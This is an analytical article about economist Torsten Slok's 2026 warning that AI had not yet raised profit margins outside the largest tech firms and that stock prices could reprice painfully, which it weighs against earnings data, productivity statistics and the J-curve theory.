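# Torsten Slok's July 2026 warning on AI productivity and a "painful repricing" of markets

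## What Slok wrote and how it became July's news

Torsten Slok is the chief economist of Apollo Global Management, an investment firm in New York. On June 30, 2026, he published a note for investors on artificial intelligence and the stock market, consisting of five paragraphs and two charts. He argued that AI had not yet raised profit margins outside the technology sector, and that share prices would fall painfully if the gains took years to arrive. The note became a news story when Fortune magazine covered it on July 6.

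Slok's note took up an existing question about whether, and how soon, AI will earn money for the businesses that buy it. A few very large companies are spending heavily on data centers and chips for AI, and investors value them on the expectation that the spending will pay off. The returns must eventually come from customers, many of them ordinary businesses, which will presumably keep paying only if AI earns them something.

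Slok joined Apollo in 2020 after 15 years on the "sell side", the banks and brokers that sell securities and research to investors, according to Kotlikoff's *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*. Before that he worked at the International Monetary Fund, partly in the division that writes its World Economic Outlook, and at the OECD in Paris. At Apollo he writes *The Daily Spark*, a newsletter that goes out to subscribers and onto the firm's website, usually as a chart or two with a few lines of text. The format leaves little room for proof, and the June 30 note makes several claims that a longer paper would have had to demonstrate.

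The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large companies listed in the United States. Investors call seven of them the Magnificent Seven: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. The S&P 493 is the rest of the index. A profit margin is profit as a share of revenue. Operating margin uses profit before interest and tax, and net margin uses profit after both. Return on investment (ROI) is the gain from an investment relative to its cost. A hyperscaler, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Alphabet, runs very large data centers and rents out computing. Capital spending is spending on lasting assets, here mostly those data centers and the chips inside them. Labor productivity is output per hour worked.

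### The argument of June 30

Slok (2026) did not number his claims, but they form a chain:

1. Profit margins outside the technology sector show no sign of rising so far.
2. The value of AI companies depends on margins in the S&P 493 rising eventually.
3. In most sectors, companies can put AI to work only slowly.
4. Share prices assume that the gains will come fast.
5. If the gains come late, share prices will go through a "painful repricing".

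Only the claim about margins is a measurement. Slok took the data from Bloomberg and Macrobond, two financial data services. Rogelberg's Fortune article, *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype* (2026), put the S&P 493's profit margins at around 10% from early 2023 to early 2026, while the Magnificent Seven's rose from about 15% to 25%. It didn't specify whether these were net or operating margins. Slok used "outside the tech sector" and "the S&P 493" interchangeably, but the 493 include chip and software companies such as Broadcom and Oracle.

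Slok used his strongest wording to link margins to valuations, writing that the value of AI companies "rests entirely" on the promise of higher margins elsewhere. The reasoning is that today's prices depend on expected future earnings, which have to come from customers who profit from what they buy. This is plausible, but "entirely" seems too strong. A company might pay for AI because its rivals do, and pass the savings on to its own customers through lower prices. Its margin would stay flat, but the AI supplier would still get paid.

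Slok raised the reverse case himself. AI companies measure and bill usage in tokens, which are small units of text. He argued that if the cost of a token falls toward zero for most uses, there will not be enough revenue for all the hyperscalers, even if demand for computing surges. So by the note's reasoning, investors could be disappointed either because buyers gain too little from AI or because they gain plenty but pay too little for it. News coverage mostly focused on the first possibility.

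Slok wrote that software and technology firms can fold AI into their own products "overnight". Other companies have to rebuild their processes and settle who may use which data and how, and he thought this could delay the gains well beyond what the market expects. His list of slow sectors includes health care, banking, insurance, energy, defense, drugs, manufacturing, transport, construction, education, legal services and the public sector. Together they make up a very large part of the economy, though public schools and government agencies have no profit margins that could affect a share index. He gave no timetable for any sector.

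He also did not estimate how fast investors expect the gains to come. In the sentence that made the news, he wrote that markets will face the repricing "if the productivity hockey-stick takes five years rather than five months". In business slang, a hockey stick is a line that runs flat and then turns sharply upward. Economists have a related idea, the J-curve, in which measured productivity stalls or dips while firms reorganize around a new technology, and then rises. "Five months" is best read as a figure of speech for "almost at once". Slok cited no investor survey or valuation model to support it.

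The second chart shows expected and actual earnings as two lines that both start at 10 in 2026 and then diverge, with the gap between them labeled as repricing risk. Slok marked the values as illustrative in the small print, and a reader who skipped it could easily mistake the chart for a forecast. He drew the gap to show the shape of his argument, not to predict the size, timing or likelihood of a fall.

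A repricing, in this sense, is a fall in share prices when investors expect lower or later profits, even if no company loses money. Slok describes the same mechanism in another of Apollo's Daily Spark notes, *Could an AI Reset Expose a Stagflationary Economy?*, where he calls a correction in AI assets "The AI Reset" if it happens because investors lower their expectations of future cash flows.

The June note also describes a feedback loop. Slok wrote that companies that see no quick return will slow their AI spending, and he took the current interest in "token optimization" (getting the same work out of fewer or cheaper tokens) as an early warning of that. This evidence is ambiguous, because a company with excellent returns from AI would also economize if its bill went up. In *Torsten Slok's Mid-Year Outlook* (2026), an interview that Apollo recorded on June 8 and published on the same day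 as the note, he attributed the same behavior to tokens having become more expensive.

Slok does not say exactly how much of the market is at risk. In the conditional sentence, he writes that "equity markets" face the repricing, but in the closing line he writes that the mismatch "could" affect "many AI company valuations".

### From the note to the headline

Fortune's headline had Slok saying that AI "just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype" and called a painful repricing "very possible". The first half is close to Slok's "no signs so far", but it drops the "so far" and changes the subject from margins to productivity. A company can get more output from each hour of work and still have the same margin if competition forces it to cut prices or if the gain goes into wages. Slok's chart could not show whether that had happened. "Very possible" is also Fortune's own estimate, since Slok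 gave no probabilities, and the article's phrase "stock bubble" does not appear in his note.

The body of the article is more careful than its headline. Rogelberg quoted the conditional closing line and kept the "if". She also surrounded Slok's argument with cases that he had not mentioned, and a quick reader could credit them to him:

- an MIT study from 2025, which she called controversial, in which only 5% of companies saw a meaningful return from pilot projects with generative AI
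- Ford, which hired 350 veteran engineers to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that were not working well
- IBM, which announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States after cutting thousands of jobs the year before
- a remark by Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, that AI still costs far more than human labor
- a Boston Consulting Group survey of about 12,000 frontline employees, in which 42% reported saving eight hours a week and most said they had little or no guidance on what to do with the time
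- Ricoh, a digital services company that Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School studied

Of these cases, Ricoh's comes closest to Slok's point. Ford and IBM found that they still need people, but that is little evidence of how soon AI will raise profits. Ricoh spent about $500,000 on consultants and $200,000 a month on AI fees to process insurance claims. This cost three times as much as doing the work by hand, and the company cut the team only from 44 people to 39, though it eventually tripled the division's productivity. Cappelli concluded that the payoff was real, expensive and very slow, but this is one company's experience with one process.

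The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains outside tech could take "well beyond" …*, a short item on a technology news site, stayed closer to Slok's text. It kept the five-years condition, explained what the S&P 493 is and labeled the chart an illustrative scenario. It also added its own argument that gains in office work are hard to measure, so managers cannot act on them and the saved time disappears into the working day. If that is right, employees could be more productive even while margins stay flat.

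On July 9 Slok followed up with Apollo's *A Slower AI Payoff Would Be Everyone's Problem* (2026), which traced how a delay would affect share prices, credit and the hyperscalers' cash flow. Apollo's own wording could be as blunt as Fortune's. Its website summary of a Daily Spark note, *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, puts the financial payoff for corporate America outside tech at "zero". According to Kotlikoff, Slok said in November that there was no sign of AI in aggregate US labor productivity either, so by then he had said roughly what Fortune's headline attributed to him in July.

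### His optimism about jobs and new businesses

In the spring of 2026, Slok was better known for arguing that AI would create jobs, though July's news might make him seem like an AI pessimist. The argument goes back to the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. In Apollo's *The Jevons Employment Effect from AI* (2026), a note of April 28, Slok applied this to lawyers, accountants and consultants. He argued that as AI makes their work cheaper, clients buy more of it, and the number of firms and workers grows. He concluded that AI will raise "both productivity and employment". His chart of the effect was again an illustration, which he set beside official data on youth unemployment and new businesses.

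Slok (2026) offered radiology as a precedent in *AI Will Create More Jobs, Not Fewer*, published on June 1. The cost of PET, CT and MRI scans has fallen 70%, hospitals do many more of them, and radiologists' employment and pay have both risen. The same day, Burleigh (2026), in *Apollo chief economist says there’s ‘zero evidence’ AI is killing jobs*, reported Slok's view that employment figures from the payroll company ADP showed no job losses from AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had already used Slok's argument at a press briefing in May, citing him and the economist Alex Imas, although Amodei had earlier warned of heavy losses in white-collar work.

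The argument that AI will create jobs also has weak points. Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, pointed out that cash machines did not increase the number of bank tellers in the long run, and that accounting software cut bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew. He also noted that Slok attributed falling youth unemployment to graduates founding companies, which is different from law firms hiring more associates. A January 2026 Dallas Fed study, which Angelo cited, reported a 13% fall in employment since 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

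Slok's other reason for optimism is new companies. In April, he argued in *Continued Rise in Business Formation* (Slok, 2026) that language models "dramatically lower the barriers to entrepreneurship". He also told CBS News that experts in consulting, finance or legal services could now more easily leave and compete with incumbents.

This is slightly inconsistent with the June 30 note. In April, Slok wrote that legal and financial services were already getting cheaper and that demand was responding. In June, he listed legal services, banking and insurance among the slow-moving sectors. Both can be true if small new firms adopt AI quickly while large established ones take years. But then the first effect of AI on the S&P 493 companies would be more competition, which pushes margins down. Flat margins in the index would be weaker evidence that AI is failing to pay off, and rising margins might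 be the wrong sign to wait for. Slok did not discuss this possibility in the note.

In the mid-year interview, Slok called AI "truly revolutionary" and said he expected data center construction to keep supporting US growth. Kotlikoff, a Boston University economist who recorded a podcast with him in November, described him as cautiously bullish and much more optimistic than Kotlikoff himself, while noting Slok's concession that AI still has to deliver major productivity gains to justify the spending. Expecting AI to change the economy is consistent with thinking that AI shares cost too much.

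### Apollo's stake in the argument

Slok's employer, Apollo, has a great deal of money in the AI build-out. It is an alternative asset manager, which means it invests mostly in private loans and privately owned companies rather than public stocks and bonds. It also owns Athene, a retirement services business. In a press release of June 9, three weeks before the note, Apollo (2026) reported about $1.03 trillion in assets under management and said it was leading a $35 billion financing with the chip company Broadcom to supply Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of computing capacity.

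That was the largest of several deals. In January, Apollo (2026) announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for a vehicle that buys Nvidia chips and leases them to a subsidiary of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Apollo funds also own Stream Data Centers, a data center developer that announced the purchase. Apollo counts over $40 billion of investment since 2022 in what it calls next-generation infrastructure, including renewable energy and some deals that had not yet closed.

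A slow payoff could cost Apollo money on this side of its business, which makes Slok's warning more credible. But Apollo also competes with the stock market for investors' savings. In Apollo's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), on August 4, its chief executive, Marc Rowan, complained that some ten stocks made up nearly half of the S&P 500 and offered private markets as the way to diversify. On the same call, its president, Jim Zelter, said he expected the AI build-out to absorb more than $8 trillion and saw an "enormous opportunity" for private capital to finance part of it. A warning that public AI shares are too expensive fits that sales pitch, as does Slok's advice in the mid-year interview to put more money into fixed income (bonds and loans that pay regular interest) and less into riskier assets such as shares.

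The two positions are compatible because shareholders and lenders face different risks. A share loses value as soon as investors expect profits to come later. A lender is owed fixed payments and loses money only if the borrower cannot make them or if the collateral is worth too little when the borrower fails. Zelter told analysts that Apollo looks for loans that borrowers pay down over time, so that it does not depend on the equipment's resale value at the end. Apollo can therefore finance the chips while its economist doubts the share prices, as long as the borrowers can keep paying.

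Apollo prints a disclaimer under the notes that the opinions are the speaker's and not necessarily the firm's, and nothing in the public record suggests that its deals determined the content of this one. The conflict of interest matters least for the margin figures, which anyone with access to the data can check, and more for the claim that investors have priced in fast gains, for which Slok offered only his own judgment.

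## Profit margins outside the largest technology companies

Slok's case starts with a gap in profit margins that Fortune reported in July. Margins rose from about 15% to 25% at the Magnificent Seven and stayed near 10% at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Slok had published a version of this comparison in October 2025, and he returned to it in August and October 2026.

### Slok's other charts

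Apollo's 2025 chart, *Profit margins rising for the S&P7 and declining for the S&P493*, tracks analysts' average forecast of 2025 profit margins as they revised it between January and October of that year, with the starting value set to 100. The forecast rose for the seven companies and fell for the other 493. Both changes were small. The chart's scale runs only from 92 to 108, so neither forecast moved by more than 8%, or 0.8 percentage points for a company with a 10% margin. Analysts might also have cut their forecasts because of tariffs, wages or interest rates, and the chart cannot separate these effects from those of AI.

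By August, Slok had broken the results down by sector. Slok (2026) wrote in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* that the S&P 493 was spending heavily on AI, but the spending was not showing up in its margins. Health care margins had halved since 2015. Margins had stayed near 6% in consumer staples (such as food and household goods) and near 8% in consumer discretionary (purchases people can put off). Energy and materials margins had lost most of their gains from 2022 and 2023, and real estate margins were flat. He attributed the few real improvements to an ordinary cyclical recovery.

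The breakdown makes it harder to argue that a few weak sectors are masking gains elsewhere, but it also shows that margins depend on much besides AI. Health care's decline began years before companies could buy generative AI, and whatever caused it could easily outweigh a modest gain from AI. Energy and materials margins follow commodity prices. Slok did not explain how he distinguished cyclical improvements from technological ones. If he counts flat margins as evidence against AI and attributes rising margins to the business cycle, it's hard to see what result would have counted in AI's favor.

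Slok's note of October 24 added figures for revenue per worker, adjusted for inflation (Maruccia, *The AI boom is happening at seven companies*, 2026). Revenue per worker at the Magnificent Seven rose from $550,000 in 2022 to almost $800,000 in 2026, while at the S&P 493 it had stayed at about $550,000 since 2019 (SiliconANGLE, *Apollo analysis shows no one besides the biggest tech giants is seeing …*, 2026). By the time of the note, the profit margins of the seven were approaching 30% and those of the 493 were still close to 10%, according to the description of the charts in Radar Digital's *Apollo economist questions AI's financial return in companies* (2026). Slok doubted that cheaper AI alone would change this, a prediction that the charts can neither support nor refute. He compared AI to a calculator and argued that companies' revenue depends on judgment, trust and accountability.

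Revenue per worker is a loose measure of productivity. It rises when a company raises its prices, replaces employees with contractors, or lays people off without losing sales. In *Are the AI Boom’s Benefits a Big Tech Monopoly?*, Duprey attributed part of the gap to such layoffs at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which had hired heavily between 2020 and 2022.

The size of the gap is uncertain too. Duprey, writing around the middle of 2026, reported Slok's figures for revenue per worker as about $270,000 for the Magnificent Seven, $195,000 for the S&P 493 and $122,000 for the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies. These are far below October's levels. If they cover a single quarter, a full year would come to about $1.08 million for the seven and $780,000 for the 493, which doesn't match October either. Growth for the seven also differs, at 20% since the start of 2023 in the earlier figures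 and about 45% since 2022 in the later ones. In both sets the seven are well ahead of the 493, by about 45% in October's and 38% in Duprey's. Revenue per worker at the smallest companies has fallen 14% since early 2023.

### What a flat margin can hide

The S&P 493 includes Micron, which makes memory chips, and the Magnificent Seven includes Tesla, which mostly makes cars, so the two groups do not cleanly separate technology companies from the rest. Investors also coined the name "Magnificent Seven" in 2023 for the shares then leading the market. A group picked for its success is likely to look better than the remaining companies, regardless of AI's effects.

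Even with cleaner groups, the comparison would mostly be between companies that sell AI and companies that buy it. A seller's margin can rise without any gain in productivity. If chips are scarce, a chip maker can charge far more than they cost to make, and part of its higher margin is then a higher cost for its customers. Slok made much the same point in his August note, writing that the boom was showing up in "the sellers' margins, not the buyers'". Radar Digital pointed out that charts of this kind do not establish that AI caused the trend in either line, and cannot rule out gains at individual companies.

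How visible should a real gain be? Suppose a company has revenue of 100 and costs of 90, so its margin is 10%. It adopts AI, which cuts its other costs by 0.9 and costs 0.4 to run. The net saving is 0.5. What happens to the margin depends on how much of the saving competition forces the company to hand to its customers in lower prices:

| | Before AI | Company keeps the saving | Half goes to customers | All goes to customers |
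|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 99.75 | 99.5 |
| Costs, including AI | 90 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Profit | 10 | 10.5 | 10.25 | 10 |
| Margin | 10% | 10.5% | about 10.3% | about 10.05% |

If half the saving goes to customers, AI raises profit by 2.5% after covering its own cost, but changes the margin by only about 0.3 percentage points.

Ordinary fluctuations are much larger than that. John Butters, an earnings analyst at the financial data company FactSet, estimated in *S&P 500 Reporting Highest Net Profit Margin in More Than 15 Years* (July 2026) that the net margin of industrial companies had fallen from 12.3% to 10.7% in a single quarter. A single company can move the average for the whole index. Butters put the S&P 500's net margin at 15.7% with Alphabet and 14.4% without it.

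The flat line in Slok's chart is decent evidence against large, widespread gains that companies keep for themselves. If half the saving goes to customers, raising the margin from 10% to 12% takes a net saving of about 3.6 per 100 of revenue, seven times the saving in the example. If most large companies had achieved that and kept half, the increase should have been visible by early 2026, unless something else was pushing margins down at the same time. The chart provides little evidence about small gains, or about gains that competition forces companies to pass on to customers.

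### Results for the second and third quarters of 2026

Slok's June chart ended with the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, the earnings of the S&P 493 were 31.8% higher than a year earlier, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (Butters, 2026). That was their fastest growth since late 2021. In October 2025, when Slok charted falling margin estimates, analysts had forecast growth of only 11.4% for that quarter, according to *Earnings Insight* (FactSet, 2025).

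The Magnificent Seven's earnings grew even faster, by 118.5%, but much of that growth came from investments. Alphabet booked $98 billion of other income, mostly because shares it owns had risen in value. Amazon booked $53.4 billion, mainly from its stake in Anthropic. Earnings at the other five companies grew 43.2%. US accounting rules count these investment gains as profit, but they come from investors' valuations of AI companies rather than from sales to customers. If Slok's October chart uses net margins, some of the rise toward 30% may also come from such gains.

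Butters's figures also give a rough estimate of the S&P 493's contribution to the index's 52.0% earnings growth: about 24 percentage points, or a little under half. Earnings grew 31.8% at the 493 and 118.5% at the other seven companies, so the 493 must have earned about 77% of the index's profits a year earlier. With Alphabet and Amazon left out, the 493 supplied more than three quarters of the growth.

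The 493's margins must have risen too. Revenue for the whole index grew 15.5%, and since the 493 take in most of it, their own revenue growth cannot have been much higher. If profits grow 31.8% while revenue grows 15.5%, the margin rises by about 14%, for example from 10% to 11.4%. The 493 earned about two thirds of the index's profits in the quarter, and the index had a net margin of 17.0%. Their margin would therefore have been about 11.3% even if they had taken in all of the index's revenue, so the true figure must be higher. FactSet uses earnings that exclude one-time items for many companies, so its margin levels may not be comparable with Slok's Bloomberg data. Different accounting is less likely to explain a change this large within a single year.

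In October, Slok nevertheless called the 493 companies' margins flat. A rise of one or two points may look flat on a chart that also shows the seven's 30% margins, and he might have used a different measure of profit. But "near 10%" described the years up to early 2026 better than it described the second quarter.

The sources of the rise matter more for Slok's argument, and the evidence on them supports him better. Two of the five companies that contributed most to the index's earnings growth, Micron and Chevron, were in the S&P 493. Semiconductor industry earnings, including Nvidia's, rose 142%. Energy companies' earnings rose 146.3% on revenue growth of 42.4%, which Butters attributed partly to an average oil price 45% higher than a year earlier. AI data centers buy memory chips, so Micron belongs with the sellers in Slok's scheme, even though his division of the index puts it with the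 buyers. Chevron's profits depend on the oil price.

Margins at the rest of the 493 are harder to interpret. Banks, insurers and other financial companies, many of them in industries that Slok had listed as slow adopters, increased earnings by 22.0% on 14.2% more revenue, so their margins rose by about 7%. Some of that increase came from one-time gains, which made up $1.56 of JPMorgan Chase's $7.70 in earnings per share. Tariffs that Nike expected to recover made up $0.52 of its $0.72 in earnings per share. Health care was the only sector whose earnings fell. They dropped 6.5% because of charges at two drug makers, Gilead Sciences and Merck. Without those two companies, the sector's earnings would have risen 18.1%, much faster than its revenue.

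AI may have affected these numbers, but its effect can't be isolated from the sector totals. A better test of Slok's claim would leave out chip makers, other AI suppliers and energy companies, remove one-time gains, and compare companies that use AI heavily with similar companies that do not.

The net margin of the whole index rose from 13.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 13.2% in the fourth, as Butters reported in February, and then to 14.8% in the first quarter of 2026. It reached 17.0% in the second quarter, the highest since FactSet began tracking the figure in 2009. Without Alphabet and Amazon, it would have been 15.1%, still a record.

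Earnings growth then spread further beyond the Magnificent Seven. Around the start of November 2025, with some third-quarter results still to come, FactSet reported that the seven's earnings were growing more slowly than those of the other 493 companies. It also reported the index's second-highest net margin in more than 15 years, which would put that margin between 14.8% and 17.0%. If the 493 earned roughly the same share of profits as in the second quarter, they supplied more than 75% of third-quarter earnings growth.

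On November 3, Slok wrote that S&P 500 earnings growth had "surged to nearly 40%", without specifying the period or splitting the figure between the seven and the rest. He used it to argue that the economy might be about to grow by 10% a year before inflation, and that interest rates would therefore stay high. Ten days earlier, he had written that AI was bringing the rest of corporate America no financial payoff. Both statements can be true if the profits came from chips, oil and a strong economy, but he didn't discuss their source in the November note.

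### Gains that do not reach shareholders

Incumbents' margins may also be a poor measure of AI's effects. A year before the June note, Slok was more hopeful and thought the growing number of companies using AI made a rise in productivity more likely "over the coming quarters". The economist Brad DeLong of the University of California, Berkeley, discussed Slok's views in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* (2025) and asked how large the rise would be. He expected the productivity revolution to come through "a series of small, cumulative changes", if history was any guide. On that view, three years of flat margins are roughly what one would expect early on, and they are weak evidence of the technology's eventual effect.

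A stronger objection is that the gains to users and new businesses may matter more than the profits of established companies. Someone who gets a good translation or a clear explanation of a contract for almost nothing is better off, even if no S&P 500 company earns more as a result. Slok also expects new businesses to form, but their profits would mostly not count toward the index's margins because young companies are rarely in it.

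In an article about what executives say about AI on earnings calls, Fortune (2026) warned that AI's payoff might turn into cheaper and more abundant output that nobody earns much from. It compared this to what happened to New York taxis. Google Maps briefly helped make a taxi medallion, the license to operate a cab, one of the most valuable assets in the city, but then Uber arrived and broke the taxi companies' hold on the market within a few years.

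There is an answer to this in Slok's argument, which is about share prices rather than whether AI is good for people. In his view, AI companies need customers who profit enough to keep paying, and free benefits to users do not cover the cost of a data center. In August he went further, Fortune (2026) reported, telling readers that the boom's profits were "currently being funded by investors rather than earned from customers", with the companies that make AI models and applications running at a large operating loss. New businesses only partly solve this problem if they, too, pay for AI with venture capital.

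This is convincing for free use, but less convincing for businesses that pay for AI and pass the savings on. In the last column of the table above, the company passes its entire net saving on to its customers, and its margin is almost unchanged at about 10.05%. It still has good reason to keep paying its supplier 0.4 a year, because if its rivals have cut their prices by the same amount, giving up AI would leave it with revenue of 99.5, costs of 90 and a margin of about 9.5%.

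So Slok's premise that customers must profit from AI can hold without the rise in margins he is waiting for. It requires a company's margin to be higher than it would have been without AI, and no chart of actual margins shows what it would have been. A gain that companies pass on as lower prices should still be visible in output per hour worked, because economists adjust that measure for price changes.

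## AI in the productivity statistics

In June 2025, Slok hoped that wider use of AI would lift productivity. He based this on a Census Bureau survey of 1.2 million firms, which he described in Apollo's *Productivity Gains Are Coming*. Nine percent of the firms had used AI to help produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Even a single use of voice recognition could qualify a firm, under the definition in the accompanying chart, Apollo's *More companies are using AI* (2025).

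Eight months later, on February 14, 2026, Slok wrote in Apollo's *Waiting for the AI J-Curve* that AI "is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", meaning the figures for employment, productivity and inflation. He was adapting the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark, known as Solow's paradox: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Computers did eventually show up in the statistics. In a 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago puts US productivity growth at nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, about twice the rate of the 2010s.

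Slok left open whether AI would follow the same path, writing "Maybe there is a J-curve effect" and then "Maybe not." He thought it would depend on how companies in each sector use AI, because competition was pushing the price of the models toward zero. He also concluded from three years without visible effects that AI would probably help workers in some sectors rather than replace them in all. That doesn't really follow, because data that don't yet show AI's effects are weak evidence of how it will eventually affect workers.

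### How statisticians measure productivity

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in the August edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026), calculates labor productivity by dividing an index of real (price-adjusted) output by an index of hours worked. The headline figure covers nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76% of GDP in 2025. It excludes farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households, so the public schools and agencies that Slok lists as slow adopters cannot slow its growth.

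Output per hour can rise because workers have better technology, but also because they have more equipment, or because a busy economy keeps them fully occupied. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to separate these. It compares output with all the inputs combined. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills, the two measures are related like this:

growth in output per hour ≈ growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

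If capital earns 40% of income and equipment per hour grows by 2%, output per hour rises by 0.8% with no change in TFP. TFP is closer to what people usually mean when they say AI makes an economy more efficient. But statisticians calculate it as a remainder, so it includes every error in the other terms. It is also published late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* for 2025 did not come out until November 2026.

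The quarterly figures for output per hour come out sooner but are much noisier. The Bureau states them at annual rates, compounding one quarter's change over four quarters. A reported rate of 3.6% is a rise of about 0.9% since the previous quarter, and an error of 0.1% in the level of output becomes an error of 0.4 percentage points in the reported rate.

Revisions to productivity growth are often larger than any plausible effect of AI. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) estimated that productivity grew 2.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025, but by August it had lowered that estimate to 1.6%. It raised its estimate for the third quarter from 4.9% in the January edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026) to 5.2%. In March, the agency also lowered its estimates of hours worked for all six quarters from the spring of 2024 to the autumn of 2025. It left output unchanged, so the revision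 raised measured productivity in every one of those quarters.

### How data centers affect the figures

Data center construction counts as output when it happens, whether or not the data center later proves useful. Suppose an economy works 1,000 hours and produces $80 of output per hour, or $80,000 in total. If ten of those hours move to designing chips and building data centers, where an hour yields $200, output rises to $81,200. Productivity rises by 1.5% before the new data centers are in use and without AI making any of its users more efficient. Imported chips and servers don't add to this gain because statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP. Total factor productivity (TFP) should remove most of the effect if the higher output per hour comes from the capital and skill behind each worker.

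The spending is large enough to matter. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reported that investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 12.7% for business investment overall. Stephen Messer, who founded the AI company Collective[i], argued in October that growth would look even flatter without the data centers (*AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, 2026).

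In the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), Alisdair McKay noted that capital spending by the five largest data center investors may approach $1 trillion by 2027. That would be nearly a fifth of total US private investment, which is about $5.5 trillion. Yet private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, partly because homebuilding has shrunk. McKay said that such a good opportunity would be expected to increase investment, but "we have not done that in the aggregate". So AI has not caused a general investment boom, though a shift from building houses to designing chips could still raise output per hour, as in the example above. According to the review, productivity gains from technological revolutions take time, and AI's net economic effect is uncertain.

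AI spending can also push measured productivity down. DeLong gave the example of Amazon, which needs a website, a warehouse and a truck to sell a product. With AI, it also needs a language model, servers and AI programmers to sell the same product. Customers may like the new interface, but if they don't pay extra for it, the national accounts record more inputs for the same output.

### The J-curve

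Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, Daniel Rock and Syverson published their model of this problem in 2021, in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Their premise is that a company adopting a technology like AI or electricity has to train people and redesign its processes. This work is an investment because it makes the company more productive later, but accountants usually record it only as a cost. If a company pays employees to put up an office building, statisticians count the building as output, but if it pays the same employees to reorganize a department, statisticians count only their hours.

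In simplified notation, the central result is:

T − M ≈ (a × i) − (b × u)

T is true TFP growth and M is measured TFP growth. The unmeasured investment grows at rate i, and a is its size relative to output. The stock of finished processes grows at rate u and earns a share b of output. Early on, companies rapidly increase their investment in new processes while they have few finished ones, so the right-hand side is positive and the statistics understate progress. Later the investment levels off, the finished processes contribute to output, and the statistics overstate progress because they count gains from the earlier investment as efficiency gains.

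Take a company whose employees work 1,000 hours a year. One year, it assigns 50 of those hours to redesigning its work around AI, and the new process then adds $3,000 a year to its output:

| | Before | Year of the redesign | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on ordinary work | 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Hours on the redesign | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Measured output | $100,000 | $95,000 | $103,000 |
| Output including the redesign | $100,000 | $100,000 | $103,000 |
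| Measured growth in output per hour | | −5% | +8.4% |
| Growth including the redesign | | 0% | +3% |

The company invested $5,000 of labor and earned $3,000 a year from it, but the statistics show a slump and then a boom. Even the 3% is a return on that investment, so true TFP growth is zero in both years.

Syverson wrote for the Economic Innovation Group that for earlier technologies, the understatement of productivity could last well beyond a decade, with a cumulative error in the double digits. He thought it too early to say where the United States is on the AI curve.

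### Telling a J-curve from no effect

The J-curve's weakness as an answer to Slok is that it predicts slow measured growth in the early years, which is also what would happen if AI were useless. Since the early phase may last more than a decade, its supporters could explain away almost any disappointing number until the mid-2030s.

The aggregate data don't show the dip. Syverson puts labor productivity growth at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, against 1.5% in the 2010s. Growth might have been higher still if statisticians had counted all the reorganization, but there would have to be a lot of it. To hide half a point of growth a year, unmeasured investment would have to rise every year by half a percent of output, so after three years companies would be spending 1.5% of output more on it than before.

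Better evidence would have to come from comparing companies that adopt AI with similar companies that don't. If there is a J-curve, adopters should first fall behind and then overtake the others, and those that spent most on training and redesign should gain most. If AI has no effect, adopters should fall behind and stay there, or never differ at all. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used market values in 2021 to estimate how much hidden capital companies had built up. That is reasonable if investors are roughly right on average, but Slok claims they are wrong, so share prices can't settle the question here.

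For each sector, Syverson compared the change in its contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the employment-weighted share of companies using AI in 2025. Sectors that used more AI accelerated more, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. Retail was the main exception, with low adoption and a large acceleration. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and chance becomes a much less likely explanation. Syverson was right to admit that dropping it was living "dangerously", because removing the least convenient point would strengthen many weak correlations. The later period also begins three years before ChatGPT came out, so the pandemic could account for much of the change.

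The timing also makes it harder to credit AI, because the acceleration started when AI investment was still tiny compared with the economy. Syverson noted that it coincided with a burst of job changes and new businesses after the pandemic. AI could have taken over as a cause since then, and he thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the faster growth lasts. *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarized a Kansas City Fed analysis, which found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the recent gains even as AI use spread.

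### Brynjolfsson's case that the takeoff has begun

Brynjolfsson thinks the upturn may have already started. He argued this in the Financial Times in mid-February 2026, around the time of Slok's J-curve note, and Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?* quotes the main passages. The Labor Department had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 by 403,000, to 181,000, but GDP had apparently kept growing, at a rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. More output from hardly any more workers means higher productivity, and Brynjolfsson estimated that it rose roughly 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He described this as a move from an investment phase into a "harvest phase".

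His numbers have not held up well. He wrote before the official GDP figures for the year came out on February 20, so the 3.7% must have been a preliminary estimate. In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that nonfarm business output grew at a rate of only 1.3% that quarter. It put productivity growth for all of 2025 at 2.1%, still well above 1.4%. But 2025 does not look like a turning point, because productivity in the slightly broader business sector, which includes farms, grew faster in 2024 (3.0%) than in 2025 (2.2%).

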